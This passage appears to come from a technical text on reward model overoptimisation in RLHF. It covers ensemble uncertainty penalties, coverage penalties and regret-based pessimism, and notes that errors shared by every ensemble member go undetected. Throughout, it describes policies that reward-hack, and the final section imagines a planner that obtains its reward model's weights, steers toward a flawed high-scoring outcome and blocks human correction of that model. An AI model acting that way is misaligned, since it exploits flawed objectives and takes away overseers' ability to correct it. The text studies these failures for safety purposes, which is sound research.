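Dearnaley's correction needs an error bar on every estimate, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a score. A common way to get one is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same preferences and measure how far apart their scores are. In inverse reward design, the candidate objectives disagreed about lava because the prior allowed for both good and bad lava, whereas the members of an ensemble disagree about an unfamiliar answer only if their training happened to push their scores apart.

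### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning K scores r̂₁, …, r̂_K into one:

- the mean, m
- the minimum, min r̂ᵢ
- the mean minus a variance penalty, m − λv, where v is the average squared distance of the scores from m

Taking the mean reduces the effect of one member's mistake but applies no discount for disagreement. Taking the minimum is the worst-case planning of the previous section, with trained models in place of sampled objectives. The third rule lets the developer choose the severity of the discount through λ, but a good value on one reward scale is wrong on another, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

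Reward's lack of a fixed zero point also causes problems for ensembles. Two models can rank every answer to a prompt identically while one scores each answer five points higher. The variance is then large for every answer, and the minimum is always the lower model's score. To correct this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

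Coste and colleagues mostly used five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They optimised with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, which changes the policy itself. Overoptimisation occurs when the true score begins to fall as the learned reward rises. In best-of-n sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, even with n as high as 12,500, but the mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

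The experiment also shows that optimisation can push a policy towards outputs on which the reward models disagree. When PPO maximised the mean of reward models trained on the noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times during training. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%.

These results concern the reward model's error, r̂ − r_h. A larger reward model supplied the labels and also served as the true objective, so r_h and u differed only by random mistakes the researchers added to the labels. The experiments therefore had no systematic proxy error and could not test whether the ensemble would miss it.

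### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their rules as separate heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity r with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. Then they imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a price proportional to the KL divergence between them. Write τ for that price. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

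r̃ = minimum over Q of [ E_Q(r) + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

To solve this, let C = E_p[exp(−r/τ)] and define a tilted distribution Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/τ) / C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting the definition of Q* shows that for every Q

E_Q(r) + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) = τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ log C

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match. The adversary therefore does best with Q = Q*, which leaves

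r̃ = −τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

In finance this is known as the entropic risk measure. For large τ it can be written as a series:

r̃ = mean − variance/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − …

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean, which is negative when the scores have a long tail on the low side. As τ grows without limit, every term after the first vanishes and only the mean remains. If p is Gaussian, the series stops after the variance term, so the variance penalty is exact with λ = 1/(2τ). At the other extreme, the lowest score dominates the average of the exponentials. For K members, r̃ always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus τ log K, so it approaches the minimum as τ goes to zero.

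Suppose ten reward models score a suspicious answer, and eight give it 1 while two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| τ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact r̃ | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.6 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | −0.98 | −31.4 |

At τ = 1 the Gaussian formula discounts too little, because it ignores the long tail that the two low scores create. At τ = 0.1 it discounts far too much. Its value of −2.6 is below every model's score, and no reweighting of the ten scores could produce it. (The table divides the sum of squares by K, as Coste and colleagues do. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1, which turns 0.28 into 0.24 and −2.6 into about −3.0.)

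Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the shape of their distribution. With five members and Gaussian scores, even the variance estimate has a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. The recommendation is sensible when τ is large compared with the spread of the scores. When τ is small, the exact formula at least stays within the range of the models' scores.

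### Two coefficients, two jobs

The KL coefficient β scales the policy's penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and τ scales an imaginary adversary's penalty for moving away from the ensemble's scores. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, which gives −β log E[exp(−r/β)] in general and mean − variance/(2β) for a Gaussian. This avoids having to tune λ. But they say the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide", and suggest multiplying β by a constant to get a different degree of pessimism.

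The size of that constant matters a great deal. In their PPO runs, Coste and colleagues used β = 0.01 and values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Since λ = 1/(2τ), this corresponds to a τ between 1 and 5, or 100 to 500 times β. Setting τ equal to β would have meant a λ of 50. At that setting, the exact formula would have behaved quite differently from the Gaussian one, but it would have nearly equaled the minimum, exceeding it by at most 0.016 with five members.

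A smaller β makes the policy favour overestimated answers more strongly, so it may be wise to discount disagreement more heavily when β is low. But a developer might also lower β because the reference policy is poor and the system has to move far from it to become useful, which is not evidence that the reward models are less reliable. The two coefficients are separate discounts, one for distance and one for disagreement, but both mainly address errors that grow as the outputs change. They therefore do not give a developer one margin for shift error and another for proxy error.

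Uncertainty alone does not imply pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging it over the possible rewards. This gives +β log E[exp(r/β)], or mean + variance/(2β) for a Gaussian, so an uncertain answer gets a bonus. Penalizing uncertainty instead requires the designer to assume that a hidden error is more likely to hurt than to help, just as Hadfield-Menell had to assume that strange terrain was more likely to be lava than a magic carpet.

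### How good current uncertainty estimates are

A variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the size of the error. An early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), found that an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly correlated with its error, although the correlation improved as the ensemble grew. It also found that using the disagreement to choose which answers people should compare next gave no significant improvement on real human data.

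*RewardUQ* (2026) is a broader benchmark. It compares four methods, all of which produce a reward and an error bar:

- 20 small neural networks on top of one frozen language model
- eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of a shared language model
- one model run 20 times with different parts of its last internal representation switched off at random
- a single linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

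The researchers trained these on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and counted a prediction as confident if the error bars of the two answers did not overlap. They ranked the methods by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

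The Bayesian output layer did best in most settings, but the 20 small networks beat it on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a model already fine-tuned to predict preferences gave higher accuracy and more predictions that were both confident and correct, especially for the two methods that leave the language model frozen. Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

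Calibration looked better. In most cases, the predicted probability that people would prefer an answer differed from how often they did prefer it by an average of less than 10 percentage points. The upper and lower bounds were usually wrong by less than 4 points, but this error rose sharply for the 20 small networks on the largest general-purpose model.

An error of 10 percentage points in preference probability is less reassuring when converted to reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 80% corresponds to a reward lead of 1.39 and 70% to a lead of 0.85, so confusing the two gives a reward error of about 0.5. Confusing 95% with 85% gives an error of 1.2. Because optimisation acts on the reward, the same error in probability does more harm among the answers that a model rates most confidently.

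*RewardUQ* also leaves out the two conditions that matter most for a safety margin. The benchmark scores calibration against preference labels, so it tests how well r̂ predicts r_h but measures nothing about u. Its researchers also chose not to train a policy on the rewards, so that they could assess the quality of the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Estimates that are well calibrated on a fixed set of answers may not remain so once a policy is trained to produce answers that score well.

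### What different random seeds reveal

Eisenstein and colleagues had already studied that situation in 2023. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, making 25 reward models for each size and task. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, being a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are factually consistent with the article.

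The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed more in how they scored summaries that one of them had selected. When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds gave the same summary 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. For summaries drawn without selection, all three averages were 0.67. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed an overestimate of 0.25 points, less than half the 0.53 points revealed by changing the pretraining seed. A discount based only on disagreement between fine-tuning seeds would have been at least 0.28 points too small.

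The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting policy. When the summary with the highest mean score was chosen from 64 candidates, the ensemble with different pretraining seeds won 90.0% of the comparisons and the one with different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, while single reward models averaged 85.3%. The rule for combining scores made little difference. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the pretraining-seed ensemble's win rate to 88.3%, though the more cautious rules did slightly better for the smallest reward models.

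Reinforcement learning pushed the policy much further and made the difference between the ensembles clearer. With the mid-sized reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's score for the fine-tuning ensemble from 1.66 to 1.56, a sign of overoptimisation, but raised the score for the pretraining ensemble from 1.85 to 2.04. With the smallest reward models, the same change lowered both ensembles' scores. Different pretraining seeds therefore delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

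Even these figures may be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same labels as the reward models it was used to judge. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare the outputs. Ensembles helped by this measure too, but it showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning than the first evaluator had.

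### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded them. The assistant increasingly answered in lists. Reddit summaries became about twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

Lists made up about 8% of the answers that raters preferred and about 8% of those they rejected, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. After training, about half of the answers were lists. This looks like a shared error in the reward models' extrapolation, r̂ − r_h, although nobody asked the raters to judge the new answers. Length is harder to classify. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, perhaps for good reason, and training carried that preference far beyond anything in the data. In either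 case, low disagreement does not even show that the reward model matches the raters. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

Such agreement can come from the language model that the reward models share. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, along with many variations of that question, and recorded how each reward model scored the possible answers. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair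 from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Gemma model's top answers were versions of "Love" and the Llama model's were versions of "Freedom". The language models showed the same pattern before any preference training. The members of an ensemble built entirely on Gemma would share Gemma's leaning, so disagreement between them would not reveal it. Mixing base models would turn some of that shared error into visible disagreement.

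No mixture of base models helps with an error in the labels. Suppose that every member's score for an answer is too high by the same amount, c. The mean rises by c, and so does each score, so the distance between each score and the mean stays the same. The variance is therefore unchanged. The minimum rises by c, and so does the entropic formula:

−τ log E[exp(−(r + c)/τ)] = c − τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

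All three rules pass the whole error on to the policy, and the discount is the same as if c were zero. An ensemble that learned the raters' taste for flattery perfectly would therefore apply no discount to it. (Disagreement among the raters themselves is a different signal, but here they agree as well.)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, turn this into a statement about what anyone could learn from the scores. Split each member's error into a shared part c and an individual part eᵢ, all independent of one another and with an average of zero. Then

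variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(eᵢ)/K

expected disagreement = Var(eᵢ) · (K − 1)/K

Adding members shrinks the individual part of the mean's error but leaves Var(c) unchanged, and disagreement does not depend on Var(c). No other statistic computed from the scores can recover it either, because for any function h of the prompt and answer, one can add h to the true objective and subtract it from every member's error without changing any score. In the chatbot example, five scores of 0.8 fit equally well whether flattery is worth 0.8 and the models are right or it is worth 0.2 and all five are wrong.

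The shared error also affects how much an ensemble overstates the score of the answer it selects. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors' tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the average overstatement for the best of n answers is at most √(2V log n), plus any constant error that applies to all answers to the prompt. For Gaussian errors, V is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and the shared error c and each member's own error eᵢ both have variance 0.5. A developer who assumed that the members' errors were independent would estimate V as 0.5/5 = 0.1 and set a margin of 0.83 for the best of 32 answers. The correct V is 0.6, which gives a margin of 2.04.

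Reward models in real ensembles seem to share much of their error. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since they measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake in that model looks like an error that all four share. Measuring against two reference models whose mistakes are independent would remove this distortion, because the covariance between the two sets of measured errors would reflect only the ensemble's own errors.

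Finding two such yardsticks is difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that were not in the ensemble. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to disagree about which answers were better. For mathematics, they could use the correct answer as one of the yardsticks, which removes most doubts about u. They then tried to put an upper limit on the variance of the ensemble's error, using 80 pairs of answers. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the limit useless. They calculate that it would take about 100,000 pairs to reduce the allowance to the size of the estimate.

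## Coverage penalties: discounting answers unlike the training data

A coverage penalty reduces the reward where coverage is poor, meaning where the reference data poorly represent the outputs that a policy produces. Unlike an ensemble's discount, it does not depend on disagreement between reward models. The penalty targets shift error, but a theorem from 2010 shows that a developer needs to know more than the distance from the data.

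### What distance from the data can bound

The theorem comes from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns classifiers that choose between two labels. For every classifier in a given class,

target error ≤ source error + divergence + joint error

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the distribution it learned from, and target error is how often it is wrong on the new one. Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and the divergence is the largest such gap for any pair. The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

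The proof compares any classifier h with h*, the classifier with the lowest sum of source and target errors. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds that on the source by at most the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

For a reward model, the source is μ and the target is π. Held-out comparisons from μ give the source error, and unlabelled outputs from both distributions are enough to estimate the divergence. Estimating the joint error requires labels for the new outputs, and its meaning depends on which labels are treated as correct. If these are raters' judgements, the joint error is large only when no reward model in the class could predict them well on both old and new outputs. It also reflects raters' mistakes if the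 new outputs are judged against the truth instead.

The chatbot from the first section shows the difference. An answer counts as acceptable if its score is above 0.5. The reward model accepts all three kinds of answer, the raters would reject only the strange kind, and the true objective accepts only the plain kind. The source error is zero because the reward model agrees with the raters on everything in μ. If the class contains every possible rule, the divergence equals the total variation distance, 0.6. The two terms that a developer can measure add up to 0.6, yet the reward model is wrong about 80% of the new output. The joint error accounts for the remaining 0.2. Flattering answers occur under both distributions, so no single rule can match the raters on the old ones and the truth on the new ones. The rule with the smallest combined error rejects flattery, which contradicts the raters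 on 20% of the old output.

The bound is exact here and does not count the overlap twice. Strange answers contribute 0.4 of the 0.6 divergence, and the growth in flattery contributes the other 0.2. The flattery already present under μ is part of the joint error. A developer could base a margin for shift on the first two terms, but that margin would not cover the joint error.

The divergence is hard to use with real reward models. Two policies rarely produce the same long answer, so if the class of reward models is flexible enough to fit any pattern, the divergence is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is trivial. A useful coverage penalty therefore has to ignore most conceivable errors.

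Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a similar bound for numerical rewards. For any a > 0,

E_π|r̂ − u| ≤ (1/a) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref exp(a · |r̂ − u|)]

where E_ref is the average over outputs from π_ref. In the chatbot example, with μ as the reference, the best choice of a is about 13 and gives a bound of 0.91, close to the actual 0.84. But calculating it requires the error on the strange answer, which the reference policy produces once in a million times. A developer who knew u for every answer in an ordinary sample would see no error above 0.6. By raising a, they could bring the calculated bound as close to 0.6 as they liked, well below the true figure.

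### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, narrow the set of possible errors by considering only reward models that still explain the recorded comparisons. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and looks for the reward r that minimises

[the highest E_π(r) − E_ref(r) that any best-of-n policy π can reach] + η · L(r)

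Here L(r) is the prediction loss, which is low when r makes the recorded choices probable, and η is its weight. The first term lowers the score of whatever policy would exploit r, and the second keeps r from departing too far from the data. Subtracting the reference policy's score removes the arbitrary zero point that caused problems for worst-case planning in inverse reward design.

Searching over policies inside a search over rewards is usually unstable, but best-of-n sampling makes the policy search trivial. Every best-of-n policy draws its candidates in the same way, so the policy that scores highest on a reward r is the one that uses r to choose among them. In each round, PET samples 64 answers to a prompt, picks the one the current reward model scores highest, and lowers that answer's score relative to the score of an answer from the reference policy. The same update keeps the reward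 model fitted to the comparisons.

A case with two kinds of answer shows how large the resulting discount is. Suppose raters prefer the first kind with probability p, and comparisons between the two make up a share f of the data. The policy gives the first kind more often than the reference policy does, by a share g of all outputs. If d is the first kind's lead in score, the first term of the objective is g · d. Taking L as the average loss per comparison and setting the slope of the whole objective to zero gives

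predicted preference for the first kind = p − g / (η · f)

So the discount grows with how much the policy favours the answer and shrinks with the amount of data about it. The paper's experiments use η = 10. With that value, p = 70% and g = 0.1, the predicted preference drops to 65% if a fifth of the comparisons concern this pair, and to 20% if one in fifty does. If one in a hundred does, no finite score satisfies the equation, and the score keeps falling until the policy chooses the answer less often. The discount depends on how many of the comparisons concern the pair, but not on whether the raters judged them correctly.

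Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which depends on a coverage coefficient. Write Δr for the difference between the scores that r gives two answers, and Δu for the true difference. Then

C(π) = the largest value, over all r in the class, of E(Δu − Δr) / √(E_data[(Δu − Δr)²])

or zero if that is negative. The numerator compares answers from π with answers from the reference policy, and the denominator uses the pairs in the data. (The paper's definition omits the square root, which its proof needs.) The coefficient is large when a reward model can be badly wrong about a policy while making errors that hardly show in the data. If the only error concerns one kind of answer, C(π) is g/√f. For g = 0.4, that is 4 when 1% of comparisons involve such an answer, 400 when one in a million does, and infinite when none does.

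Suppose there are N comparisons and all rewards lie between −R and R. With probability at least 1 − q, the policy π̂ that PET produces falls short of any best-of-n policy π by at most

E_π(u) − E_π̂(u) ≤ (1 + e^R)² · (C(π)² + 1) · √(6 log(M/q)) / (4√N)

where M counts the distinguishable reward models in the class. PET therefore competes with every policy that the data cover well. The formula is too loose to serve as an actual margin, however. With perfect-looking coverage of C = 1, N = 100,000 and log(M/q) = 100, which is small for a neural network, the bound is 0.54 for R = 1. For R = 3 it is about 17, although no two policies could differ by more than 6.

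The theorem also assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that the raters' choices follow it, so r_h equals u and proxy error is zero. Because u is in the class PET selects from, the proof can show that the reward PET selects, r̂, overestimates the new policy, relative to the reference policy, by at most η · (L(u) − L(r̂)). When the choices follow u, that difference in loss is small. When raters favour flattery, u fits their choices worse than r̂ does, however many choices there are. The theorem sets η in proportion to √N, so this part of the bound would then grow with more data. Replacing u with r_h throughout makes the theorem valid again, but its guarantee then covers only how well the policy pleases the raters.

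In the experiments, a language model with a billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with ones written by people. The table shows the share of comparisons the model's summaries won after PPO training, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
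| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on PET's model did slightly better than any other in the table. The PET policy also moved about twelve times as far from the reference policy as the policy trained on the ordinary model with the penalty, so distance alone was a poor guide to error. No theorem explains this result, since PET's guarantee covers only policies of the type its reward was trained against, best-of-64 sampling, which can reach a KL divergence of only about 3.2.

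The gain over existing methods was small. Judges preferred the PET policy's summaries to those of ordinary penalised PPO 57% of the time, but PET roughly tied with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3 against 95.0 for DPO, but PET's average over two random seeds was 96.1, which implies that its second run scored about 93.9, below DPO. The classifier that labelled the reviews for training also graded the results, so that task had no proxy error.

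### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance from the data inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, first compresses an answer into 128 or 256 numbers. An encoder gives each number a mean and a spread, and a small network computes the reward from a random draw. Training maximises

log-probability of the recorded choices − b · KL(encoded answer ‖ standard normal distribution)

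An encoder that ignored the answer would always produce the standard normal distribution and incur no penalty. Recording any detail increases the penalty, so the encoder keeps a detail only if it helps to predict people's choices. Researchers call this an information bottleneck. It made little difference to accuracy on familiar data. With Llama2-7B, a standard reward model was 73.6% accurate on helpfulness comparisons and InfoRM was 73.7% accurate. On RewardBench, which differs from the training data, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. Policies trained on InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, which suggests that the bottleneck removed some of the usual bias towards length. It would not remove a bias towards flattery, because flattery helps to predict raters' choices and training preserves such details.

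The penalty uses the compressed numbers. Let s be the representation of an answer, and let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of the representations of answers from the model before reinforcement learning. The Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In several dimensions, it penalises movement most in the directions where ordinary answers vary least. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 0.1, moving 1 away from the mean adds a distance of 0.5 along the first and 10 along the second. The policy then maximises r̂ − γD, where γ sets the penalty's strength.

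Miao and colleagues found the penalty by experiment but also derive it as a form of pessimism. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the representation, θ · s, and the comparisons give an estimate θ̂ of the weights. The true weights lie in a region around the estimate:

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)) ≤ ρ

The region is narrow in directions where answers vary a lot, since the data say a lot about those weights, and wide where answers hardly vary. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that any weights in the region give is

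θ̂ · s − ρ · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

Measuring s from m instead of from zero turns the last term into ρD. The average ordinary answer then becomes the reference point and gets no discount. Inverse reward design required the same kind of choice.

The derivation fits the system only loosely. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum, but InfoRM computes rewards with a small neural network. It also takes the worst weights separately for each answer, like the more cautious version of inverse reward design. As comparisons accumulate, ρ should shrink relative to the spread of the data, but the experimenters chose γ = 0.1 by tuning, so more data would not reduce the discount by itself. Like PET's theorem, the derivation assumes that people's choices follow the true reward.

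The same distance can serve as a warning during training. If the representations of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a known distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary answer lies beyond a given distance from the mean. In 128 dimensions, a typical answer has a distance of about 11.3, and only 1% exceed 13.0. Miao and colleagues track the share of answers beyond such a threshold. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking stood out as outliers, and the share of outliers rose sharply when training began to go wrong. With a standard reward model, stopping at that point gave better results than a KL penalty.

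GPT-4 checked for only three faults: heavy repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. A fluent, flattering answer has none of them, so the experiment shows that the distance detects some visible kinds of degeneration but does not show that it detects proxy error. The result also depended on the representation and the distance measure. Outliers in a standard reward model were not a reliable sign of hacking, and plain Euclidean distance failed to separate the hacked answers even within InfoRM.

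In tests on Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the version with the distance penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts and the version with a KL penalty on 13%, and the rest were ties. The results were much closer on prompts about harmful requests, at 30% and 24%. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM helped mainly on the harmful requests, where some hacking had remained without any penalty.

### Imperfect rewards with fresh labels

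PET and InfoRM work with a fixed set of comparisons. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has several reward models of unknown quality and can keep collecting comparisons from people. It describes each reward model by its value gap, which is how far the best policy for that model falls short of the best policy for the true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty from both. The gap doesn't depend directly on the size of a model's errors. For example, a reward model that overrates every answer by 5 points has a gap of zero, because its best policy is also the best policy for the true reward.

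Their coverage coefficient compares two policies. If π* is the best policy, then

Cov(π* | π) = average over outputs y from π* of π*(y) / π(y)

A policy that matches π* exactly has a coefficient of 1. If π* gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that gives each half the time has a coefficient of 1.64, and one that gives the first answer 1% of the time has a coefficient of about 81. Comparisons collected with a low-coefficient policy provide more information about the answers π* is likely to give.

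Huang and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, a policy with a small value gap also covers the best policy. Without the penalty, two policies could be almost equally good while sharing no answers, but the penalty rules out policies that never give some answer. The guarantee weakens sharply as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a value gap of 0.1, the coverage coefficient is at most 1.9 when β = 1, but the bound rises to about 500 million when β = 0.1.

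Their algorithm spends part of its time on ordinary exploration. For the rest, it follows whichever policy has the highest estimated value: one borrowed from an existing reward model, or one trained on the comparisons so far. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the central term of the bound on its loss at step t is

min(smallest value gap, K · Cov / √t)

where K depends on the range of rewards, and Cov measures how well the data collected so far cover the best policy. The full bound adds the costs of exploration and of finding out which reward model is best. With a value gap of 0.1, K = 10 and Cov = 2, borrowing is the better choice for the first 40,000 comparisons, and after that the developer's own data win.

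The two quantities in the minimum resemble proxy error and the error from limited coverage. The developer incurs only the smaller one because the algorithm can switch between two policies. A developer with a single learned reward can't choose between the errors, since both affect the same score. The comparison also relies on new labels that follow the true reward. Huang and colleagues define the true reward as whatever determines people's preferences, so if the raters like flattery, an existing reward model that dislikes it would appear to have a value gap.

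### The cost of penalising novelty

A good new idea can be as unlike the training data as a bad one, as with Armstrong's laser and acid. The PET policy that did best had moved so far from the reference that an ordinary KL penalty would have excluded it. In an extreme case, a system that loses reward for unfamiliar outcomes might try to prevent the world from changing. A small, safe trial can reduce an uncertainty discount by showing how good an idea is, but a fixed penalty on distance remains until someone updates the reference data.

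Wang and colleagues propose to change what the system is cautious about. Most pessimistic methods, including those above, guard against a low value. Wang and colleagues guard against high regret, the difference between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same possible reward. For each prompt, they treat as possible any list of rewards whose absolute differences from the learned scores add up to at most B. Write πᵢ for the probability of answer i. Caution about value then means choosing the policy that maximises

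E_π(r̂) − B · maxᵢ πᵢ

because the worst case lowers the reward of the most probable answer by B. Caution about regret means minimising

maxᵢ(r̂ᵢ − B · πᵢ) − E_π(r̂)

because the worst case raises the reward of an answer that scores well but that the policy rarely gives. The first rule spreads probability evenly over the leading answers. The second keeps most of it on the top answer and gives some to close competitors.

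The chatbot's three scores show the trade-off when B = 1.

| Answer | r̂ | Value rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Plain | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the unfamiliar answer is a good new idea worth 1.5, the regret rule averages 1.4 and the value rule averages 0.9. If it is worthless, the regret rule averages 0.2 and the value rule averages 0.4. Flattery is worth 0.2 in both cases. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule does at least as well as the value rule whenever the learned reward ranks all the answers correctly, even if the scores are wrong. Shift error is dangerous because it can put a bad answer at the top of that ranking.

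They also compare the two rules by coverage. The bound for the value rule depends on the largest ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and that answer's probability in the data. The bound for the regret rule replaces the policy's probability with the difference between two policies' probabilities. If a good policy gives a rare answer 31% of the time, a close rival gives it 30% of the time, and the data contain it 0.1% of the time, the first ratio is 310 and the second is 10. Uncertainty about an answer cannot affect the choice between two policies that give it equally often. The second ratio may be no smaller than the first when the policies have little in common.

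In training, the regret rule becomes a bonus for answers that score well but that the policy seldom gives, the opposite of a novelty penalty. B grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the standard. At the best point of each run, the regret method had raised the larger model's score by 1.43, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a variant that compares several answers to each prompt. The value version reached 0.79, and an earlier version of InfoRM, without the distance penalty, reached 0.87. A developer could find these best points only with access to the larger model.

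The method also needs an estimate of how wrong the learned reward is. Wang and colleagues set the initial B by comparing the learned scores with a stronger reward model's scores on a small sample, and also used the stronger model to tune the other settings. B therefore misses any proxy error that the stronger model shares.

### Plans that nobody has tried

All of these methods learn about the policy from outputs it has already produced. A system that can plan might find a flaw in its reward model without producing anything that people could check. Suppose the feedback is perfect, so there is no proxy error, but it is expensive, and the developer still trains a reward model to predict it. The reward model is accurate on every outcome so far but wrong about some outcomes far from the data, just as an image classifier can rate a meaningless pattern as more dog-like than any photograph of a dog.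 A capable planner could gain access to the reward model's weights, calculate which outcome would score highest, and work out a sequence of actions that leads to it.

This kind of reward model hacking undermines the usual remedy of collecting new labels as the policy changes. People can label a new outcome only after it has happened, which is too late if the first attempt is catastrophic. The planner might also foresee that people would correct the reward model, and prevent the correction because it would lower the planner's score under the current model.

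A detector for unfamiliar outcomes has an easier task than a reward model because it only has to recognise that an outcome is strange, not judge its value. But if the detector's output is subtracted from the reward, the planner will maximise the new score and favour outcomes that the detector misses. The cautious rules above do not solve the problem either. If the unfamiliar answer in the last table were worth −100 instead of 0, the value rule would earn about −33 on average and the regret rule about −80. Both rules assume that the errors for a prompt add up to at most B, which was 1, and nothing in the familiar data would have shown that B should be over 100.

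## Correlated proxies: a bound that uses both errors

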